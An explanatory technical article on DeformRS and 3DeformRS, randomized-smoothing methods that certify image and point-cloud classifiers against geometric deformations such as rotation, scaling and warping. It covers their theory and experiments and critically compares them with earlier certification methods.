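# DeformRS and 3DeformRS: Certifying Image and Point-Cloud Classifiers Against Input Deformations

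## Deformed inputs and the idea of a robustness certificate

DeformRS and 3DeformRS are methods for proving how far someone can rotate, shift, stretch or warp an input before a neural network classifier might change its answer. *DeformRS* (Motasem Alfarra, Adel Bibi, Naeemullah Khan, Philip Torr and Bernard Ghanem, 2022) covers images. *3DeformRS* (Gabriel Pérez, Juan Pérez, Alfarra, Silvio Giancola and Ghanem, 2022) extends the method to point clouds, which represent 3D objects as lists of point coordinates. Ghanem, the last author on both papers, is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST).

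A deformation here is a change in the position of an input's parts rather than in the brightness of its pixels. DeformRS and 3DeformRS both adapt randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed for changes in brightness.

### Why a small rotation can change the answer

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers. Rotating a photograph of a dog by five degrees leaves the dog recognizable to a person, but it moves the dog's edges and textures to different cells of the grid, which changes a large share of the numbers. Ordinary training uses labeled pictures and does not require the classifier to give two grids the same label when they show the same dog.

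Shifting a picture can change a convolutional network's label, even though the network applies the same small filters across the whole picture. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) cites earlier work that attributes this to the way standard networks downsample between layers, which leaves the grid too coarse for the detail it carries. Making the model larger only partly helps. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the worst one-pixel shift for each photograph changed the label from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, in about 6.5% of cases. With nine-pixel shifts, the label changed in about 16%.

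Rotations do more damage. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to roughly a tenth of the image in each direction, trying 775 combinations per picture and keeping the worst. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). Even random transformations from that range could reduce accuracy by up to 30%.

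Those networks are old, but newer models have the same weakness. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that every image classifier tested lost accuracy roughly linearly as the rotation grew from 0° to 20°. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text can judge if two images show the same content, and rotation was consistently the hardest transformation.

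Protecting a classifier against changes in pixel brightness does not also protect it against deformations such as rotation. The size of a change is usually measured as the distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images, and even a slight rotation makes that distance very large. A proof that covers only small distances therefore does not cover the rotation. Engstrom and colleagues also found in experiments that protecting networks against pixel changes did not make them robust to rotations and shifts.

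### Why attacks are not enough

The obvious way to test a defence is to attack it by searching for a small perturbation that changes the network's answer. If the search finds none, that shows only that one particular attack failed, and the network may still not be robust. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that stronger attacks later broke most of the defences supported only by this kind of evidence.

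The evidence is weaker still for deformations. Most attacks follow the gradient, adjusting the perturbation step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. Engstrom and colleagues found that, over angles and shifts, the error has many local peaks where such a search gets stuck, and that trying every point on a grid worked much better. But a grid search can miss errors between its points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At 31 values per parameter, a single angle requires only 31 trials per image, but six parameters require nearly 900 million.

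A certificate replaces the search with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the classifier's prediction. An input's certified radius is the largest perturbation size the proof covers.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the technique its now standard form. It starts with any trained network, called the base classifier, and an input x. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of x, runs the copies through the base classifier and averages the outputs. This procedure defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, which returns the class with the highest average. The symbols p_A and p_B denote the averages for the top class and the runner-up. If the base classifier names one class per copy, these are the two classes' shares of the vote.

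A wide gap between p_A and p_B means that the vote can't swing quickly as the input moves, and the gap converts directly into a radius. For Gaussian noise the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the input, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A standard normal draw falls below 1.28 about nine times in ten, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The formula limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

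The proof rests on the worst base classifier that could have produced these votes. With two classes, A and B, this is the classifier that returns A on 90% of the original cloud of noisy copies and loses the most votes for A when a perturbation δ shifts the cloud. By an argument in the style of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on optimal statistical tests, its border between A and B is flat and perpendicular to δ. Its vote for A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where ‖δ‖₂ is the length of δ. This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64. Every other classifier with the same original vote does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any perturbation longer than R, the winning class changes for some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B.

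Uniform noise gives a simpler formula:

R = λ · (p_A − p_B).

Each coordinate of the noise is now uniform between −λ and λ, and the formula limits the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Yang and colleagues credit this bound to Lee and colleagues (2019). With one coordinate, the bound holds because the noisy copies fill a window of width 2λ, and sliding the window by a distance d replaces at most a fraction d/(2λ) of its contents. So p_A falls and p_B rises by at most d/(2λ) each, and A stays ahead while d is below λ(p_A − p_B). With λ = 0.5 and the same votes as before, the radius is 0.4. It can never exceed λ, whereas the Gaussian radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

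Neither argument depends on the base classifier's architecture, so smoothing works on networks of any size. The base classifier must still handle noise well, or p_A will be too low to certify much, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The arguments also hold regardless of what the noisy numbers represent, so DeformRS and 3DeformRS add the noise to quantities such as a rotation angle. For a single angle, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms both equal its absolute value.

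### Estimating the vote, and the cap on the radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by Monte Carlo sampling, because computing it exactly for a neural network would mean averaging over infinitely many noisy copies. They use a small first batch, 100 copies in their experiments, to pick the candidate class. They then use a separate and much larger batch of n copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. The true p_A falls below this bound with probability at most α. They set α to 0.001, as do both deformation papers, so for each input the chance of issuing a wrong certificate is at most one in a thousand. Over 10,000 test images, that allows up to ten wrong certificates on average.

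The procedure sets p_B to its most pessimistic value, one minus the lower bound on p_A, as if every vote not for A had gone to a single rival. The Gaussian radius then becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the uniform radius becomes λ(2p_A − 1), with the lower bound in place of p_A. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. It therefore misses some robustness that could be certified. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with two probabilities can certify an input whose top class has less than half the vote. For example, with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, that formula gives a Gaussian radius of about 0.36σ, while the simplified version gives no certificate. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, accordingly states the radius with a separate confidence bound on each probability.

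For the same share of votes, more copies give a larger certified radius. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the copies A and σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound is just under 0.9 and the radius is about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 1,000 copies, the radius is about 0.56.

The other effect is a ceiling on the certified radius. Even if the network classifies all n copies as A, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), because a classifier whose true p_A had that value would still produce this result with probability α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.99993, and the Gaussian radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ however robust the network is. For 1,000 copies, the bound is at most about 0.993 and the radius about 2.5σ. DeformRS uses 100,000 copies per input and 3DeformRS uses 1,000. A million copies would raise the ceiling only to about 4.3σ. The ceiling matters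 little for uniform noise, where 1,000 unanimous copies already certify about 0.986λ out of a possible λ.

Certification is therefore slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. Making a prediction without a radius, using 100 copies of the image, took 0.15 seconds.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it is close to ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as r grows. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, with σ = 0.25, has a certified accuracy of 67% at radius 0, 49% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0. The zero follows from sampling alone, because the number of noise samples limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 here. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.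 At σ = 1.00, the same kind of network still has a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0, but its certified accuracy at radius 0 drops to 44%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) in *MACER* to compare such curves using a single number. The ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counting as zero, and it equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

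Both deformation papers report ACR, but their certified accuracy curves are better evidence. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a useless classifier, one that gives every input the same label, can reach any ACR if the sampling budget is large enough. Easy inputs also dominate the average. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one input adds as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Rankings can also change with the number of copies. On a balanced two-class problem, Sun and colleagues compared the useless classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input. The useless one had the higher ACR at 50 and 200 copies, but the lower at 100. The two deformation papers use different sample counts, which is one reason not to compare their ACRs with each other.

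### Earlier ways to certify deformations

Before DeformRS, researchers had two ways to certify a classifier against deformations. The first, bound propagation, computes the range of outputs a network can produce over a whole set of deformed inputs and checks that the correct class scores highest throughout that range. According to Alfarra and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2019) did this with intervals, Balunović and colleagues (2019) tightened the ranges with linear programming, Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) recast the transformation as an extra layer of the network, and Ruoss and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to general smooth warps. These proofs have no failure probability, which is an advantage over smoothing. But they require solving a linear or mixed-integer program (an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers), which limits them to small networks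 and small images. 3DCertify, the corresponding tool for point clouds, has the same problem, and Pérez and colleagues call the amount of computation it needs impractical. The second way was randomized smoothing tailored to particular transformations, by Levine and Feizi (2019), Fischer and colleagues (2020) and Li and colleagues (2020). Some of this work scaled to ImageNet, but it either handled one transformation at a time, such as rotation or translation, or required the transformation to be "resolvable", which roughly means that applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with different parameters. DeformRS aims to keep the scalability of smoothing while covering many kinds of deformation with one theorem.

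## How DeformRS certifies image classifiers

DeformRS, by Alfarra and colleagues, uses the voting procedure of randomized smoothing but adds noise to an image's deformation rather than to its pixel values. DeformRS-VF ("vector field") adds independent noise to the position of every pixel. It covers every possible warp but can certify only tiny ones. DeformRS-Par ("parametric") adds noise to the few numbers that define a deformation, such as the angle of a rotation. It can certify large deformations, but only of a kind chosen in advance.

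### Noise on pixel positions

Let p be the list of grid positions at which a program reads an image x, with two coordinates per pixel. A deformation replaces p with p + v(p), where the vector field v is the list of displacements. The new positions usually fall between grid points, so the program must estimate the brightness there. DeformRS uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in which closer pixels count for more. A position three tenths of the way from one pixel to its right-hand neighbor gets 70% of the first value and 30% of the second. I_T(x, p) is the image produced by reading x at the positions p.

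With f as the base classifier and ε as the noise, the smoothed classifier of DeformRS-VF is

ĝ(x, p) = E[f(I_T(x, p + ε))].

In words, the program jitters the reading positions at random, resamples the image, runs the base classifier and averages the outputs over many such draws. Theorem 1 concerns an extra displacement ψ that an attacker adds to the positions. If class A has the highest average, p_A, and the runner-up has p_B, then A remains the answer for every ψ that satisfies

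- ‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ(p_A − p_B), for noise uniform between −λ and λ;
- ‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

These are the familiar smoothing formulas, except that they now limit displacements instead of changes in brightness.

### Why the old formulas still hold

The proof relies on the Lipschitz property. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A neural network may switch labels after a tiny change in its input, but averaging its output over noise removes these abrupt changes.

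For a fixed image x, let h(p) = f(I_T(x, p)) be the base classifier's output when the program reads x at positions p. The function h maps a list of numbers to class scores between 0 and 1, and ĝ averages h over noise added to that list. With uniform noise, the averaged score of any class changes by at most ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ). With Gaussian noise, the averaged score can change fastest near one half and only slowly near 0 or 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 so that the same limit applies everywhere, and the transformed score changes by at most ‖ψ‖₂/σ.

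After a displacement ψ, the transformed score of A is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖ψ‖₂/σ, and the transformed score of any rival is at most Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖ψ‖₂/σ. A's score therefore stays higher as long as ‖ψ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which gives the Gaussian formula for the radius.

The argument holds for any function h whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Interpolation is part of the function whose output the method averages, so it needs no separate treatment. For the same reason, the numbers in the list don't have to be pixel positions, and DeformRS-Par uses this flexibility.

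### Why the vector-field version certifies only tiny warps

Alfarra and colleagues report that DeformRS-VF reaches a certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST at a radius of 2 pixels. That radius limits the length of the whole vector field, not the movement of each pixel, so it allows one pixel to move by 2 or four pixels to move by 1 each.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Moving all of them by 2 pixels gives a field of norm √(784 × 2²) = 56. (For an image of M × N pixels, Alfarra and colleagues print this norm as √(2MN), about 40 here, but the correct expression is 2√(MN), which strengthens their point.) If every pixel moves by the same amount, a radius of 2 allows a shift of one fourteenth of a pixel. Rotating the digit by 10° also produces a field of norm about 56. The uniform-noise version is even worse, because a horizontal shift of 2 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 1,568.

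Adding more noise does not solve the problem. With 100,000 copies, the Gaussian radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so a radius of 56 would require σ of nearly 15 pixels on each coordinate, more than half the width of the image. That much noise would make the digit unrecognizable. Even at far lower noise levels, the average certified radius on MNIST fell from 4.01 pixels at σ = 1.4 to 1.05 at σ = 4.2.

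On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the average certified radius rose from 3.73 at σ = 1.6 to 14.61 at σ = 14.4, although the images are only 32 pixels wide. A network that reads pixels from such scattered positions probably relies on overall color, which survives the scattering. Color helps to separate ships from frogs but not a 3 from an 8. Even a radius of 14.61 corresponds to a uniform shift of less than half a pixel. At a radius of 2 pixels, Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10.

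Certificates for tiny warps are still useful because attackers can fool networks with pixel displacements too small for a person to notice. The theorem covers all such displacements within the certified radius, including a warp confined to one patch of the image. But certifying against visible rotations as well requires a space of deformations with fewer dimensions.

### Noise on the parameters

Most everyday deformations depend on a handful of numbers, however many pixels they move. DeformRS-Par writes the vector field as v_φ, where φ is that short list of parameters, and defines

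g̃_φ(x, p) = E[f(I_T(x, p + v_{φ+ε}(p)))].

For a rotation, the program draws a random angle, computes where each pixel moves, resamples the image and classifies the result. Corollary 1 applies the two radius formulas to the deformation's parameters. The prediction stays the same when the parameters change from φ to φ + ξ, as long as ‖ξ‖₁ or ‖ξ‖₂ is within the corresponding radius. The proof is the same as the previous one, with parameters in place of positions. It allows the field to depend on the parameters in any way, so it covers rotations, whose fields involve sines and cosines of the angle.

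If the noise on the angle is uniform with λ = 54°, and the averages are p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 54° × (0.9 − 0.1) = 43.2°. When p_A is estimated from 100,000 copies, 90% of which are classified as A, the radius falls slightly, to about 42.9°.

Alfarra and colleagues scale every image so that its coordinates run from −1 to 1 with the center at zero. In these units, the displacement of the pixel at (n, m) takes the following forms.

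| Deformation | Number of parameters | Displacement at (n, m) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | (t_u, t_v) | Gaussian |
| Rotation | 1 | (n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ, n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1)) | Uniform |
| Scaling | 1 | ((α − 1)n, (α − 1)m) | Uniform |
| Affine map | 6 | (an + bm + e, cn + dm + f) | Gaussian |
| Truncated cosine warp | 2k² | A sum of slow cosine waves | Gaussian |

An affine map is any combination of rotation, scaling, shear (slanting the image) and translation. The cosine warps produce deformations that affine maps can't. The discrete cosine transform can express any vector field as a sum of waves, and DeformRS keeps only the k × k lowest-frequency waves for each of the two directions. The experiments use k = 2, which gives eight parameters. These warps look like ripples in a photograph or a change of handwriting in a digit.

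DeformRS-Par reached certified accuracies of about 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 against cosine warps at a radius of 0.2. These scores are hard to interpret because it is not obvious how much bending a radius measured in wave coefficients allows. Alfarra and colleagues therefore resort to showing sample images from inside the certified region.

### One certificate for combined deformations

The affine version can certify a combination of deformations without a new proof. The user works out which affine parameters the combination produces, finds the largest norm they can reach, and checks whether the certified radius is at least that large.

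One example is a shear by a factor s followed by a rotation by θ. For the rotation alone, a and d both equal cos θ − 1, b is −sin θ, and c is sin θ. Shearing first adds s cos θ to b and s sin θ to d, and the shifts e and f stay at zero. The squares of the six parameters sum to s² − 2s sin θ − 4 cos θ + 4. For rotations between −2° and 2° and shears from 0 to 2%, this sum is largest at θ = −2° and s = 0.02, where its square root is 0.0651, so any image with an affine radius of at least 0.0651 is certified against the whole family. By this test, Alfarra and colleagues certified 91.28% of CIFAR-10 images and 43.6% of ImageNet images. Balunović and colleagues had used linear programming to reach 54.2% on CIFAR-10 for the same family.

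A harder test combined rotations of up to 10°, scaling between 0.8 and 1.2, and shifts of up to about 4 pixels on MNIST or 5 on CIFAR-10. Covering this combination requires a certified radius of 0.503, which DeformRS achieved for 79.78% of MNIST images and 50.41% of CIFAR-10 images. Alfarra and colleagues knew of no earlier certificate for this combination.

The affine certificate is weaker for any single family of deformations, because it has to cover every affine map of the given norm. On MNIST, the affine network has a certified accuracy of 90% at radius 0.3, which corresponds to a pure translation of 4.2 pixels or a pure rotation of about 12°. A network trained only for translations still has at least 90% certified accuracy at 7 pixels, and one trained only for rotations has more than 96% at 30°.

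### The experiments

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet50 that already classified photographs well for another 30 epochs. In each case, they randomly deformed the training images in the same way as they later would for certification. The rotation and scaling scores therefore come from different networks, each trained for one type of deformation.

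The closest competitor was *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), which uses a separate smoothing strategy for each type of transformation. The next table gives certified accuracies in percent, with the competing scores as Alfarra and colleagues list them.

| Deformation | Dataset | DeformRS-Par | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | MNIST | 96.85 | 95.60 |
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 91.82 | 63.80 |
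| Rotation up to 10° | ImageNet | 39.00 | 33.00 |
| Scaling up to 20% | MNIST | 98.70 | 96.80 |
| Scaling up to 20% | CIFAR-10 | 90.30 | 58.40 |
| Scaling up to 15% | ImageNet | 42.80 | 31.00 |
| Translation up to 5 pixels | MNIST | 99.20 | 96.80 |
| Translation up to 5 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 84.80 |
| Translation up to 5 pixels | ImageNet | 48.20 | 63.30 |

The two columns report slightly different guarantees. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) explains that, because of interpolation, two successive image transformations do not add up to a single one, and methods differ in whether they account for this. The small leads on MNIST also mean little in themselves, because Li and colleagues evaluate on 500 images per dataset, which leaves a sampling error of about one percentage point at scores this high.

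DeformRS has large leads on CIFAR-10, but some of the competing numbers are doubtful. For rotations of up to 10°, Alfarra and colleagues list 63.8% for Li and colleagues' method, but the published version of Li and colleagues' paper reports 70.6%. Alfarra and colleagues also list 87.8% for Balunović and colleagues' method, which would put it second, four points behind DeformRS-Par. Li and colleagues report 62.5% for that method. The 87.8% may have been entered in the wrong column, since Alfarra and colleagues list the same score for the method on MNIST. With both corrections, DeformRS-Par would lead by about 21 points.

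DeformRS does clearly worse than the method of Li and colleagues on ImageNet translation. Alfarra and colleagues attribute this to the base classifier, and their curves support that explanation. At radius 0, the network classifies only about 52% of the images correctly, which is below the 63.3% that Li and colleagues certify at 5 pixels. Its certified accuracy then drops only about four points between 0 and 5 pixels. The network is robust to shifts but inaccurate, so better training should help more than a better certificate. Li and colleagues went on to certify 50% of their ImageNet test images against shifts of up to 100 pixels, filling the strip left empty by the shift with a mirror image of the picture.

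### How much noise, and how far the certificates reach

For rotations, Alfarra and colleagues trained and certified a separate network at each of ten noise levels, from λ = 18° to λ = 180°, and reported the best certified accuracy at each radius. They found that the scores at the radii in the table hardly depend on λ, so picking the best of ten should not inflate them much.

The formula helps explain this, because certifying 10° requires about 78% of the vote for class A at λ = 18° but only about 59% at λ = 54°. Wider noise also makes each copy harder to classify, but a network trained on rotated images loses little accuracy as the range widens. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 47° at λ = 54° and 132° at λ = 162°, both above 80% of the maximum the formula allows. On ImageNet, it was about 30% of the maximum at λ = 108° and 28% at λ = 162°, mainly because the networks misclassify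 most of the images.

DeformRS-Par still certified at least 80% of the images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 against rotations of up to 100°. Certificates this wide are not always desirable, because a 6 turned by 100° can look the same as a 9 turned by 80° the other way. No classifier can correctly certify both digits of such a pair out to 100°.

For scaling, the certified accuracy was at least 90% on MNIST for changes of up to 50%, 80% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 40%, and 40% on ImageNet for changes of up to 20%.

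### Cost

Li and colleagues report that certification usually takes under 100 seconds for an MNIST image, under 200 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, and around 200 to 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet image. Their procedure for rotations is slow because it divides the range of angles into many short intervals, 556 in one CIFAR-10 timing test. It bounds the interpolation error within each interval and then estimates the vote at each angle from up to 10,000 noisy copies, stopping early when possible.

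DeformRS certifies an image with a single vote over 100,000 copies and needs no bound on the interpolation error. It uses the public code from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's original smoothing paper and the same number of copies, so their 110 seconds per ImageNet image is a rough guide to its running time, excluding the extra work of resampling each copy. The single vote also yields a radius, whereas Li and colleagues' procedure for rotations checks one range of angles chosen beforehand. Because DeformRS gives a different guarantee, the saved computation is not purely a gain in efficiency.

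### The scores in their time

Alfarra and colleagues toned down their claim before publication. In an earlier abstract, still on the first author's web page, they wrote that DeformRS-Par "outperforms existing state-of-the-art" and cited a six-point gain on ImageNet rotations. In the abstract in the 2022 conference proceedings, they called its performance "competitive" and gave the 39% without a comparison. The later wording fits the evidence better, given the loss on ImageNet translation and the differences between the guarantees.

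In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alfarra and Ghanem, with Alhamoud and Hammoud, used DeformRS to study whether certified robustness carries over to kinds of images that a network did not see in training. They applied it to rotation, translation, scaling, affine maps and cosine warps.

Methods without a failure probability have since become much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trained networks for certification and certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10°. Each certificate took less than a hundredth of the time needed by DeepG, the tool of Balunović and colleagues. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) adapted DeepG to run on graphics processors, making it up to 526 times as fast, and obtained certificates on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.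 They work on detecting runways for landing aircraft and rule out randomized smoothing for this task because its guarantees are not deterministic.

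## How 3DeformRS extends the method to point clouds

Most networks that classify point clouds receive only the coordinates of the points, so a program can deform an object by changing the coordinates. Pérez and colleagues used this to extend DeformRS-Par to 3D objects. Since a point's coordinates can take any value, 3DeformRS does not need the interpolation that images require.

### Deformations as displacements of points

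With p as the point cloud and f as the base classifier, the smoothed classifier is

ĝ_φ(p) = E[f(p + v_{φ+ε}(p))].

As in DeformRS-Par, φ is the list of deformation parameters and ε is the noise, and the radius formulas of Corollary 1 apply unchanged.

Pérez and colleagues call the displacements a "flow": the new position of each point minus the old one. For a rotation by the angle γ about the vertical z-axis, the point (x, y, z) moves by

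- (cos γ − 1)x − sin γ · y in the x-direction;
- sin γ · x + (cos γ − 1)y in the y-direction;
- 0 in the z-direction.

For example, a quarter turn moves the point (1, 0, 0.5) by (−1, 1, 0), to (0, 1, 0.5). The other deformations work the same way. The formulas for twisting and tapering match those in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021), which introduced 3DCertify.

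| Deformation | Number of parameters | Displacement of the point (x, y, z) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one, two or three axes | 1, 2 or 3 | As above for the z-axis | Uniform |
| Translation | 3 | (t_x, t_y, t_z) | Gaussian |
| Shearing | 2 | (az, bz, 0) | Gaussian |
| Twisting | 1 | As for a z-rotation, but by the angle γz | Gaussian |
| Tapering | 2 | (tzx, tzy, 0), where t = a²/2 + b | Gaussian |
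| Affine map | 12 | (ax + by + cz + d, ex + fy + gz + h, ix + jy + kz + l) | Gaussian |
| Affine map without translation | 9 | The same, without d, h and l | Gaussian |
| Gaussian noise on N points | 3N | A separate displacement for every point | Gaussian |

Pérez and colleagues chose uniform noise for rotations because angles beyond π radians (180°) in either direction only repeat earlier ones. The resulting certificate limits the ℓ1 norm, which for several axes is the sum of the absolute angles. The other parameters have no such bound, so they get Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 certificate. These include the parameter for twisting, which rotates each slice by an angle that grows with height. A twist with γ = 2 turns the slices at heights 1 and −1 by 115° in opposite directions. A taper with t = −1 shrinks the slice at height 1 to a point and doubles the width of the slice at height −1.

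The last row of the table is the 3D counterpart of DeformRS-VF. It is also ordinary randomized smoothing, since the coordinates are the network's input. Like DeformRS-VF, it certifies only very small displacements. With 1,024 points, the deformation has 3,072 parameters, and the highest ACR that Pérez and colleagues obtained was 0.10. If every point moves equally far, each can move about 0.003, on objects roughly two units across. If the points lie half a unit from the axis, rotating the cloud by 3° produces a displacement with a norm of about 0.84, more than eight times that ACR.

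### The four-network study

Pérez and colleagues certified four networks that differ in how they combine information from the points. PointNet processes each point separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature over the whole cloud. PointNet++ also pools features within local neighborhoods. DGCNN repeatedly links points that have similar features, and CurveNet learns to follow sequences of points across the surface. The test objects came from ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 classes, and ScanObjectNN, which has 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 classes. The scans are harder to classify because parts of each object hide other parts from the camera.

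Each object had 1,024 points, and each vote used 1,000 noisy copies. Alfarra and colleagues had trained every image network on the deformation they meant to certify. Pérez and colleagues mostly certified existing networks without changing them, or networks they had trained in the standard way, so their radii show how much robustness ordinary training provides.

3DeformRS repeated the procedure at several noise levels and kept the best result. It describes this as taking each object's largest radius in the comparison with 3DCertify, but as taking the highest certified accuracy at each radius in the appendix. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so in either case there may be no single classifier that achieves the whole curve. Choosing the best result also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001, but the best of 20 can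 be wrong with probability up to 0.02 unless the procedure corrects for the choice.

The table gives the ACR for seven of the ten deformations, with ModelNet40 first and ScanObjectNN second. Rotations and twists are in radians. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Deformation | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | 2.64 / 0.30 | 1.45 / 0.38 | 1.29 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
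| Rotation about x and z | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.31 |
| Twisting | 2.48 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 0.89 | 1.78 / 0.92 | 1.51 / 1.24 |
| Tapering | 0.50 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 1.09 / 1.02 |
| Translation | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.10 | 1.32 / 0.19 |
| Affine map | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

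PointNet's ACR of 2.64 radians, or 151°, is close to the maximum possible. With λ = π, the certified radius is 3.10 radians when all 1,000 rotated copies of an object get the same label. PointNet classifies 86% of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly, so its ACR could not exceed about 2.66. Radii this large require noise that covers nearly the full circle. When the noise covers exactly the full circle, the vote is the same for every starting angle, so no z-rotation can change the answer. The high ACR then means that PointNet labels almost all copies of an object correctly, whichever way the object faces.

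This is due to PointNet's training. The ModelNet40 version was trained on objects randomly rotated about the z-axis, unlike the ScanObjectNN version. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet's ACR for z-rotation is 0.30, the lowest of the four.

When x-axis rotations are added to z-axis rotations, PointNet's ACR on ModelNet40 falls from 2.64 to 0.31, and its rank drops from first to last. Pérez and colleagues conclude that training on one deformation does not always carry over to a similar one. The size of the drop exaggerates this failure, however, because the combined certificate uses the same λ for both angles. If PointNet cannot handle tilted objects, it gets enough correct votes only when λ is small, which also keeps the certified z-angle small even though PointNet's robustness to rotations about z alone has not changed.

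Small radii for rotations about several axes at least partly reflect a real weakness in point-cloud networks. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack that fooled one such network 95% of the time with 3D rotations as small as 2.81°.

On ModelNet40, CurveNet has the highest ACR for seven of the ten deformations and the lowest for z-rotation and twisting. PointNet has the lowest for seven, although Pérez and colleagues write that it came last on nine and first on two, which adds up to eleven deformations rather than ten. On ScanObjectNN, CurveNet again has the highest ACR for seven deformations and PointNet has the lowest for eight, as they state.

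The ModelNet40 ranking partly reflects differences in training. CurveNet's published weights came from training with random scaling and shifts of up to 0.2, which probably helps explain its score of 1.32 for translation. ScanObjectNN is the fairer test of the architectures because none of the four networks had such training there. On that dataset, CurveNet scores 0.19 for translation, well behind PointNet++ at 0.67. Its seven wins there include z-rotation and twisting, but not translation or the full affine map.

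Translation matters less in practice than you would expect from these numbers. Lorenz and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the usual preprocessing moves every object to the origin. A shift can still reach the network if preprocessing gets the center wrong, for instance because part of the object is hidden.

Ordinary accuracy predicts these radii poorly. PointNet++ and DGCNN both classify 90.03% of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly, but their ACRs for translation are 0.64 and 0.18. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ is the most accurate network, at 83.5% against CurveNet's 81.5%, yet its ACR is smaller than CurveNet's for most deformations. Pérez and colleagues therefore argue that designers should consider certified robustness as well as accuracy.

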